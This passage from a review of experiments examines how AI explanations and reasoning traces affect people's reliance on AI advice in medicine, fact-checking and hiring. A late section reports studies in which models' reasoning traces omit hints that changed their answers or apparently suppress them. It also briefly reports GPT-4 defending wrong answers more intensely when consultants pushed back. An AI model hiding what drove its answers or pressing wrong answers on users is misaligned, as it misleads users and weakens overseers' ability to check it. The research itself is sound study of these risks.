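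In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone or with a heatmap that marked the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction. With a biased model, the heatmap could mark areas unrelated to the disease, which a careful clinician could notice.

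Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps may therefore have recovered about two of the eleven points lost, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the true effect could be a small harm or a useful gain. The heatmaps did not help much with either good or bad predictions, even though the study was designed to give clinicians something to notice. They also did not appear to have the trade-off seen with the highlights on the beer reviews, which helped with good predictions at the expense of bad ones.

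### What moved intensive-care doctors

Explanations don't always make people accept more advice. In Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose the rate of intravenous fluid and the dose of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Different doctors saw the same patient with no help, with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, with doses suggested by an AI system, or with the AI's doses and a list of the five features that contributed most to its assessment.

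The AI's suggestion alone changed fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with those of unaided doctors. With an explanation, the change was 85. The vasopressor dose changed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute either way. The explanation therefore didn't increase the doctors' adherence to the advice. They rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and several commented that the listed features made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the advice alone might already have moved the doctors as far as they were willing to go.

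This result is a counterexample to the idea that any explanation will persuade. It doesn't show whether the explanation helped doctors tell good advice from bad, because such patients have no agreed correct dose and the researchers did not sort the suggestions into right and wrong. Two groups of doctors could change their prescriptions by the same average amount even if one group followed better advice than the other.

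In a later study by the same team, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room while wearing glasses that recorded where they looked. For each of six patients, they chose a dose, saw the AI's recommendation with four explanations around it, and could then change their dose. For two of the patients, the AI's recommendation was clearly dangerous, either an extreme overdose or an extreme underdose.

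The experiment tested whether doctors look more at explanations when the AI's advice is bad, as they should if they use explanations to catch bad advice. The doctors did look more at the AI's screen in the unsafe cases, with an average of 962 fixations (when the eye rests on one spot) against 704 in the safe cases, but almost all of the increase went to the recommendation itself. Each explanation drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. This difference was not significant, though a sample of 19 could easily have missed a real one. The doctors' later reports of how useful they found an explanation did not match how much they had looked at it.

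For the vasopressor, the doctors did not simply follow the advice: their final doses were on average 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute away from the unsafe recommendations and only 0.04 from the safe ones. They seem to have recognised an absurd dose as an experienced prescriber might, without much help from the explanations. But the design gave the explanations little chance to help. For each patient, the four explanations were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so they contained no flaw that could reveal an unsafe dose. No group saw the recommendations without explanations. The eye movements fit the view that explanations did not protect these doctors from unsafe advice, but they can't establish it.

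### When the advice is right and the reasons are wrong

The clearest benefit appeared in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023). In a simulated chocolate factory, 30 people checked moulds of 81 chocolate bars for small faults, such as an air bubble or a hair. In trials with AI, a simulated AI first classified the chocolate as faulty or fine. In half of these trials, it also drew a red box around the supposed fault. The verdict, the box or both were wrong in 30% of trials.

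With the boxes, people took 1.6 seconds per mould instead of 1.9 and made errors on 8.7% of moulds instead of 14.3%. Overall accuracy can mislead, as the fake hotel reviews showed, but this gain is plausibly real, because looking inside a box is much quicker than searching 81 bars and so the explanation made the verdict much easier to check. The researchers therefore predicted that a box around an intact bar in a faultless mould would not lead people astray, because they would look, see nothing wrong and reject the alarm.

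When the mould did contain a fault but the box was around a different bar, people made more errors than they did without boxes. They spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the actual fault less often. The AI was right in these trials that the chocolate was faulty, so anyone who accepted its verdict without looking would have answered correctly. Those who answered wrongly had probably checked the boxed bar, found no fault there and concluded that the verdict was wrong too.

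People in those trials therefore relied too much on the explanation, not the advice, and rejected advice that was right. An operator could make the same mistake with the pump assistant. Suppose it correctly diagnoses a clogged strainer but cites a vibration reading that the operator knows is faulty. If the operator rejects the diagnosis because of the reading, the strainer stays clogged. A bad explanation is a reason to check the advice another way, which in the chocolate factory meant searching the other 80 bars.

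Müller and colleagues also report that the size of the error varied a good deal from person to person. They review earlier work on visual cues that found a similar trade-off in mammograms and airport luggage, where people became better at finding what a cue marked and worse at finding what it left out. The chocolate experiment extends this finding to a simpler display, where faults take effort to spot but are fairly easy to recognise.

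Wrong explanations may also do harm after the decision they accompany. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 160 people who learned to distinguish Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. The AI was GPT-4o, a language model used here as an image classifier. After a short test, participants classified twelve buildings with no AI, with the AI's answer alone, with its answer and a matching explanation, or with its answer and an explanation that did not fit the style it had named. They then classified six more buildings without help.

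| Help during the twelve buildings | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 51.3% |
| AI's answer | 65.4% |
| AI's answer with a wrong explanation | 63.3% |
| AI's answer with a right explanation | 72.5% |

People who had seen wrong explanations scored nine points lower afterwards than people who had seen right ones. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect and treat the difference as significant, but its p-value was .085, above the usual threshold of .05, and each person's final score came from only six buildings. People who had seen wrong explanations still scored 12 points higher than people who had worked alone, and about the same as people who had seen only the AI's answers. They may have learned mostly from seeing which style went with which building.

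The researchers also asked participants to describe each style in their own words and had a language model grade the descriptions. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6% on average, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the answers (p = .046). This is some evidence that they absorbed the false reasons, even if their classifications suffered little. An operator who receives a correct diagnosis with the false explanation that low inlet pressure always means a clogged strainer may later misdiagnose a half-closed valve when the assistant is switched off.

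### What later reviews made of these experiments

In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 publications and found ten studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, did not change in three, and rose or fell in the other two depending on the explanation. They associated higher trust with clear, concise, clinically relevant explanations, and lower trust with complex or contradictory ones.

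That pattern helps explain why implausible features had so little effect on the intensive-care doctors, but it provides little evidence about safety. Most of the ten studies relied on clinicians' reports of their own trust, and one had only two participants. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias in all ten as moderate or moderate to high. One of the studies they summarise did examine acceptance, among 41 doctors and pharmacists reviewing chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones, much as with the beer reviews.

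In the largest synthesis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They compared people working with an AI against the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations, although it did better than people alone. It tended to gain where the people had been better than the AI and to lose where the AI had been better, as it was in the early studies that had seemed to favour explanations.

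Neither explaining the AI's output nor displaying its confidence made a significant difference to how a person and an AI together compared with the better of the two alone. The experiments differed widely in their tasks and in what counted as an explanation, so a particular kind of explanation could still help with a particular task, as the red boxes did for most of the chocolate moulds.

The meta-analysis measured overall performance, though, so people could have accepted more wrong advice even if the average effect was near zero, as happened with the beer reviews.

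## What experiments found when language models justified their answers

Bansal and colleagues wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers to law-school questions by hand. A language model can now produce such arguments on request, in the same confident prose whether the answer is right or wrong. In three of the experiments below, the researchers gave a model an answer and had it write a justification. This procedure does not connect the justification to the process that produced the answer, so there is little reason to expect it to be faithful to that process.

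### Checking claims with ChatGPT

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowd workers to decide whether claims were true or false. Other crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling people. Half of the claims were false. The participants were divided into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims.

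One group had no help. A second saw ten Wikipedia passages picked out by a search program, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short rationale, and a fourth saw the passages and the rationale together. A fifth saw a dual explanation, which gives the case for and against the same answer. Si and colleagues call this explanation contrastive, and it came without a verdict. ChatGPT based all its texts on the same ten passages, and its verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims.

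| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict with rationale | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and rationale | 87% | 43% |
| Dual explanation | 73% | 56% |

People who read ChatGPT's rationale judged 74% of all claims correctly and took about a minute over each. Those who read the passages judged 73% correctly but took two and a half minutes over each, and people without help judged 59% correctly. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its rationale accepted the wrong verdict 65% of the time and did worse than people without help. Their overall score was also below the 78% they would have reached by copying every verdict.

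Participants spent about as long on the claims with wrong rationales as on the others. In their comments, they most often wrote that the text looked convincing, especially where it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

Compared with the single rationale, the dual explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% where ChatGPT was right. Both changes were significant. The dual-explanation group saw no verdict, but its members reached the one ChatGPT would have given 73% of the time when it was right and 44% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d', which measures how well people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, of 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the single rationale. The criterion, where negative values mean a tendency to agree with ChatGPT, moves from −0.76 to −0.23.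 With only 16 people in each group the figures are rough, but they suggest that reading both sides made people less inclined to side with ChatGPT and hardly better at telling when it was right.

Since ChatGPT was right about most claims, that shift lowered overall accuracy by roughly six points. By the formula given earlier, the shift would be worthwhile if accepting a wrong verdict were more than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

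One false claim, that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for wins, shows why reading both a supporting and a refuting text may not help. The supporting text said he ranks third, and the refuting text put him fifth. Both cited Wikipedia, so a reader who didn't know baseball could judge them only by their prose. In 41.8% of the comments that Si and colleagues analysed, people had chosen the side that seemed stronger. In another 26.9%, both texts supported the same answer, which was a useful clue that ChatGPT couldn't make a case for the other one.

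Passages alone did about as well as the dual explanation. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people's accuracy was 54% with passages alone and 43% when Si and colleagues added the rationale, though in groups this small the gap could be due to chance. The passages were not a fully independent check, because ChatGPT used them too. For about a fifth of the claims, they lacked some of the necessary evidence. On those claims ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people's accuracy also fell. An operator who checks the pump assistant's diagnosis against the same faulty gauge the assistant used is in a similar position.

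### The same answer with and without a rationale

None of Si and colleagues' groups saw ChatGPT's verdict on its own, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the rationale from the effect of the verdict. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 American adults eight trivia questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from an invented assistant called Theta.

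Theta's answer was wrong half the time. Half of its responses included a rationale, and half included links to three sources, in every combination. The researchers generated the rationales by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, using the same wording for right and wrong answers. They didn't tell participants how accurate Theta was or, after each question, whether they had answered correctly.

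| Theta's response | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| With rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| With rationale and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The d' values are calculated from the published acceptance rates, and a negative value means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. They warn that this pattern comes from the choice of questions and is unlikely to hold in general.

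Without sources, the rationale raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues conclude that rationales increase reliance on both. The evidence is weaker for wrong answers. Assuming the judgments are independent, the 95% interval for the 4.6-point rise runs from about −2 to 11, so that rise could be due to chance. But the researchers reported no significant difference between the two rises, so there are no grounds for thinking people used the rationales to tell right answers from wrong ones.

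People without sources also rated the rationales for right and wrong answers almost the same, at an average of 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale of how well Theta had justified its answer. Adding a rationale to a wrong answer raised their confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%.

### Sources and visible contradictions

By contrast, adding source links to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, and the difference between those effects was significant (p = .002). Adding them to an answer that already had a rationale raised acceptance of right answers by 1.7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 5.9. People accepted wrong answers least often, 68.2% of the time, when they saw sources and no rationale.

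Of the 308 participants, 189 opened none of the links in the four responses that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Those who opened a link still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the links generally led to accurate and relevant pages. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open links.

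When people in Si and colleagues' experiment decided correctly despite a wrong rationale, 40.7% of those decisions rested on a contradiction in the rationale's text. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. Its rationale placed his death in Massachusetts and his grave in the Bronx, so a reader could notice the error without outside knowledge.

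Kim and colleagues could measure the effect of contradictions because three of their twelve rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that Brazil has two thirds of South America's population with figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time with a contradictory rationale and 83.3% with a consistent one (p = .002). Without a rationale, the rate was about 73%.

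People thus appear most likely to accept a wrong answer when its rationale is consistent, and about as likely to accept one with a contradictory rationale as one with no rationale. This comparison is limited because the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, and the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. No rationale for a right answer contradicted itself, so the experiment also can't show how often people would reject right advice because its rationale was muddled. More than two thirds of people accepted an answer that they could have refuted by comparing numbers in the same paragraph or rereading the wording.

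Newer models may contradict themselves less often. If so, rationales for wrong answers would lose the feature that most helped these readers.

### More persuasive wording

If rationales mainly persuade, more persuasive ones might do more harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 participants. Half predicted whether American adults earned more than a certain income, and the other half predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course. All participants saw a short table of facts about each person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was wrong for about a quarter of the adults and a third of the students.

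One group on each task saw only the prediction. The other groups also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o, which was neutral, mildly persuasive, or extremely persuasive with exaggerated and manipulative language. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether the answer was correct.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays (p = .44), although the researchers had predicted that more persuasive wording would lead people to follow the AI more and make them less accurate. People did follow the AI's predictions more often with the neutral explanation than with none (p = .03), and perhaps also with the mildly persuasive one, but the effect tapered off with the extreme version, which participants may have found unconvincing. They also took much longer to decide after reading the extreme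 version, even though timing started only when the whole text was on the screen.

A plain explanation was therefore enough to increase reliance, and arguing more forcefully did not increase it further. Marusich and colleagues then analyzed right and wrong predictions separately to see why accuracy had not changed. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right. In the groups that also saw explanations, much of the increase in reliance came from following wrong predictions, so people were less selective about which predictions they followed. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main tests.

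Participants in these experiments read fixed texts that they could not question. Someone who can question a chatbot might get a correction, or a more persuasive argument for the wrong answer. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers while solving a business problem. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely its replies defended the original answers.

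### Judging proposals without an answer key

Many professional judgments, unlike trivia questions, have no known answer. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. The 228 participants, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 proposals submitted to a 2024 health equity competition should go on to the next round. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

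The paper's claims changed between versions. The early version focused on how far screeners followed the advice. With either kind of AI help, they were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. The grounds for failing one were either objective (facts a screener could look up in the application) or subjective (matters of opinion). When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds, screeners complied 12 percentage points more often if they saw its rationale. On objective grounds, the rationale made no significant difference. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

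That contrast fits the idea that a rationale influences readers most when they can't check it, although the two kinds of criteria may differ in other ways. Lane and colleagues also tracked participants' mouse movements. When GPT-4 recommended failure on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more overrode the recommendation more often, particularly when it came with a rationale. Closer reading may not have caused the disagreement, since someone who already doubts a recommendation will probably look harder for reasons to reject it.

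According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the newer version also examines the quality of decisions. It reports that recommendations alone improved decisions while recommendations with rationales did not, although people complied more with the latter. With rationales, people were also less likely to challenge wrong advice. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* adds that screeners made errors in both directions, rejecting promising proposals and passing weak ones.

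The early version's title asked whether the rationale was an advantage. In the newer version, the rationale cancels the benefit of the advice it accompanies. This claim is stronger than anything in Kim and colleagues' or Marusich and colleagues' results, and it depends on what counts as a wrong recommendation. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that four human experts supplied the benchmark. A screener who disagreed with them about a subjective matter counts as mistaken, but might have been right about the proposal.

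### Skin images judged by the public and by physicians

Two large medical studies published in 2026 bear on whether professional knowledge protects people from a persuasive rationale. One of them, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested this with photographs of skin. It came out first as a preprint and then, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

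In the preprint's first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether a spot was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. An image classifier advised them and was wrong on two of the 12. Some people saw only its verdict and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap over the photograph, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a rationale written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Because GPT-4V was justifying the classifier's verdict rather than its own, its rationale couldn't describe how the classifier had reached that verdict.

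The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's answers without AI.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Because there were only two possible answers, accuracy on wrong advice fell by exactly as much as acceptance of it rose. Compared with the bare verdict, the rationale raised acceptance of right advice by 4.8 points and of wrong advice by 6.5 points. The extra loss of accuracy on wrong advice was significant (p = .035). The rationale still produced the largest gain in overall accuracy because, as with the richer displays in the used-car study, right advice was far more common than wrong advice, in this case five times as common.

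Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the AI was right, even low-quality rationales improved people's accuracy more than low-quality heatmaps or similar photographs did. The wrong rationales seldom contained invented clinical signs and more often overstated ambiguous ones. For example, GPT-4V justified a wrong diagnosis of melanoma by pointing out that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign for melanoma, but a person without training can't easily judge how much of it matters.

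In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with AI advice that was wrong in about a fifth of cases. Correct advice helped them a great deal, while wrong advice changed the accuracy of their first choice by no more than about two points, however it was displayed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

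Another explanation is that the physicians had little accuracy to lose, since without AI their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have accepted bad advice without lowering the score. In the experiment with lay people, who started at 69.7%, each acceptance of wrong advice counted against the score. To show that the physicians resisted bad advice, one would need to know how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, which a change in accuracy doesn't measure.

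Xu and colleagues have some further evidence for their view. They gave the same task to 320 medical students and found a larger share of "deferential" participants than among the physicians (p = .037). They define deferential participants as those whose correct answers all came on cases where the AI was right. But anyone who couldn't diagnose the few cases with wrong advice would fit that definition, whether or not they had copied the AI. So the students may have been more deferential or may just have known less dermatology.

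The rationale also seemed to be the least helpful kind of advice for the physicians. It raised the accuracy of their first choice by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the verdict and confidence alone, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .268). However, it brought their confidence closer to their accuracy.

These results come from participants who had answered once before seeing the AI's advice. Others saw the advice first and answered a second time after it disappeared. Once both groups had seen the same information, their accuracy was nearly identical, both among lay people (p = .650) and among physicians (p = .572). The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice came first, but none of the tests reached significance. Among physicians, the largest increase, 19.0 points, occurred with the rationales. According to the abstract, seeing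 the AI's advice first led to worse outcomes when the advice was wrong. These results support that claim only weakly, because the figures are so uncertain and are based on two or three wrong pieces of advice per person.

### Where the radiologists' gain came from

The other medical study seems to show that a rationale helped doctors catch mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a brief answer, a differential diagnosis ranking five possibilities with a comment on each, or a step-by-step explanation of a single diagnosis.

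Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues call the last kind a chain of thought. Their example opens with the diagnosis and then lists the findings that support it, so it is a rationale rather than a reasoning trace. The brief answers averaged 63 words and sometimes paraphrased the case, while the step-by-step answers averaged 189 words. The experiment therefore compares a long explanation with a short one more than with none.

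Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation had an accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, 7.2 points higher than those with the brief answer (p = .040), and 9.7 points higher than those with the differential diagnosis (p = .004). The researchers suggest that the steps helped doctors recognise and correct GPT-4's errors. Readers can check this against the reported figures on how often the doctors followed GPT-4's diagnosis.

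| | Brief answer | Differential diagnosis | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases GPT-4 diagnosed correctly | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

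For the differential diagnosis, the table counts only the first item on the list.

The step-by-step explanation did not lead radiologists to reject more wrong diagnoses than the brief answer did. They followed 30.4% of wrong diagnoses with the steps, and 25.0% or 30.6% with the brief answer, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. They accepted a larger share of right diagnoses with the steps, and GPT-4 also got more cases right, 16 of 20 when told to explain step by step and 15 when it answered briefly. The extra case could account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gain over the brief answer, if radiologists would almost always have missed it without correct advice. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from more right advice and a greater readiness to accept it.

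The step-by-step group still did better than the group with the brief answer after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = .016), so GPT-4's accuracy probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The doctors may also have found the true diagnosis more often after rejecting a wrong one, which the rates of following GPT-4 don't measure. But when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the steps had no significant effect. That test left out many of the cases where the format could have mattered most.

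The doctors' response to faulty explanations also suggests that they weren't checking the reasoning. With the step-by-step display, they accepted correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was faulty and 90.8% when it was correct. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis from the scan and ignored the text. Unlike the primary care physicians, they were good at their task without AI. On the cases where GPT-4's performance did not depend on the format, radiologists without GPT-4 were right 77.6% of the time. This makes their resistance to wrong advice more believable than that of the primary care physicians, but the step-by-step display doesn't explain it, since doctors shown the brief answer resisted just as well.

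The difference in catching errors appears with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists who saw it followed GPT-4's wrong first choice 63.3% or 80.0% of the time, at least twice as often as those with the step-by-step explanation. In three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others.

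The cases with wrong advice were few and differed between the formats, which may explain some of this gap. Still, the result is surprising given Si and colleagues' finding that arguments for both sides made people less likely to accept a wrong answer. The results probably differ because their dual explanation came without a verdict and left readers to choose, while GPT-4's list was ranked and marked its first item as the best fit. The doctors could read about the alternatives and why each was less likely in the same text.

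## What experiments found when the model's reasoning was shown

The step-by-step texts the radiologists read were rationales. A reasoning trace, which the model generates before its answer, can contain false starts, doubts and checks that a rationale normally leaves out. Those may be the most useful parts for someone trying to catch a mistake.

Palod and colleagues print a trace in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose traces users can read, works out an integral. The trace includes a check of whether a mathematical shortcut is always valid, and a fresh derivation confirms that it is. A second model's summary of the trace applies the shortcut but leaves out the check. The omission did no harm here because the shortcut was valid and the answer was right. If the derivation had failed and R1 had used the shortcut anyway, a reader of the summary might never have known.

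According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of their models' traces, not the full traces. Length is one practical reason to do so, especially when users have little time, as an operator with a failing pump would. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had to shorten the traces of Google's Gemini for their experiment because the full ones were too long to read in a reasonable time.

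### Whether a trace mentions what decided the answer

Researchers usually test whether a model's visible reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers in which it does.

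*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that suggested answers and other biasing features in a question changed language models' answers without appearing in their step-by-step explanations. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't take length as a sign of completeness.

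Young then ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download), using 498 exam questions and six types of hint. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the type of hint. Models mentioned hints about the user's preferred answer in their traces only 53.9% of the time, and an operator with their own theory would probably give this type of hint unintentionally.

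The rates also depend on the method used to judge whether a trace mentions a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A supplier's claim that its model is a few points more faithful than a competitor's therefore means little unless both models were judged by the same method.

A simple keyword search found that about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answer texts that followed them. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence of a hint and suppress it in their answers, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) builds on the same gap. The gap may also arise because a trace often restates the question, hint included, while an answer text is short and doesn't particularly need to discuss the hint. In either case, someone who reads only the answer text will usually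 miss a hint that the trace contains. The figures don't cover summaries, which could keep or omit the hint.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a reasoning trace tends to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to reach the answer. It also cites evidence that models can keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, which makes the rest of the text "performative". If so, a trace may be more informative about a fault that takes several steps to diagnose than about one the model could name at once. However, Palod and colleagues note that models can reach correct answers through traces that make no sense to a human reader.

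All of these tests use planted hints, so the researchers know what to look for. An operator doesn't know which reading or note influenced the assistant, and can't use a faithfulness rate of 40% or 90% to determine whether the trace on the screen is complete.

### A fact that the AI did not have

Suppose the operator heard at the shift handover that a fitter had worked on the upstream valve that morning. The assistant has only the sensor data, so its reasoning would leave this out even if it were sound and faithfully shown. The operator should give the fact a lot of weight, but seeing the assistant's reasoning might make that harder.

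Chen, Gao and Liang asked 752 participants to act as hiring managers and decide whether to hire each of 40 candidates. For the first 20, participants saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the last 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which represented what a manager might learn by meeting the candidate. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had this rating, and the researchers told participants so before they began the last 20.

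The correct decisions came from a formula that gave personality fit more weight than either of the other ratings. Participants and the AI could study the same ten past decisions to work out the pattern. The researchers chose the formula so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the third rating but less accurate than people who had it.

For every candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned money for each correct decision, both before and after the advice, but didn't learn which decisions were correct. One group saw the recommendation after a short wait, with a message that the AI was thinking. A second group saw one paragraph of reasoning as well, and a third saw an extensive version with three lines of reasoning. The text appeared word by word, as it does in many chatbots.

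| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from first to second phase | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

In the second phase, when people knew something important that the AI didn't, brief and extensive reasoning each raised agreement with the AI by about four points (p < .001 for both). At the third rating, people agreed with the AI less often than before and became much more accurate, but their accuracy improved less when reasoning was shown (p = .042 for brief reasoning and p = .002 for extensive reasoning). The length of the reasoning made no difference to agreement in either phase.

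The gain could be smaller either because people did worse in the second phase or because reasoning had made them more accurate in the first, when the AI was the better judge. Chen and colleagues report modest improvements in the first phase. Separate agreement rates for right and wrong recommendations would settle the question, but they don't report them.

A rough calculation from the table suggests that most of the extra agreement in the second phase was with wrong advice. Extensive reasoning raised agreement in the first phase by 2.0 points, so it raised accuracy by at most 2.0 points, even if all the extra agreement was with right recommendations. Accuracy then improved by 3.2 points less than it did without reasoning, which left the reasoning group at least 1.2 points less accurate in the second phase. That group also agreed with the AI 4.4 points more often in that phase. Given the lower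 accuracy, at least 2.8 of those 4.4 points must have come from agreeing with wrong recommendations. This assumes that reasoning didn't help people reject wrong advice in the first phase, and it ignores chance differences between the groups.

This is the best evidence so far that displayed reasoning can lead people to give less weight to what they know. The experiment was large, and Chen and colleagues registered their plan in advance. The effect appeared even though participants had committed to a judgment before they saw the advice. But the effect was modest, and the participants did a simplified task online. An experienced operator might give more weight to the news about the valve than these participants gave to a rating of personality fit.

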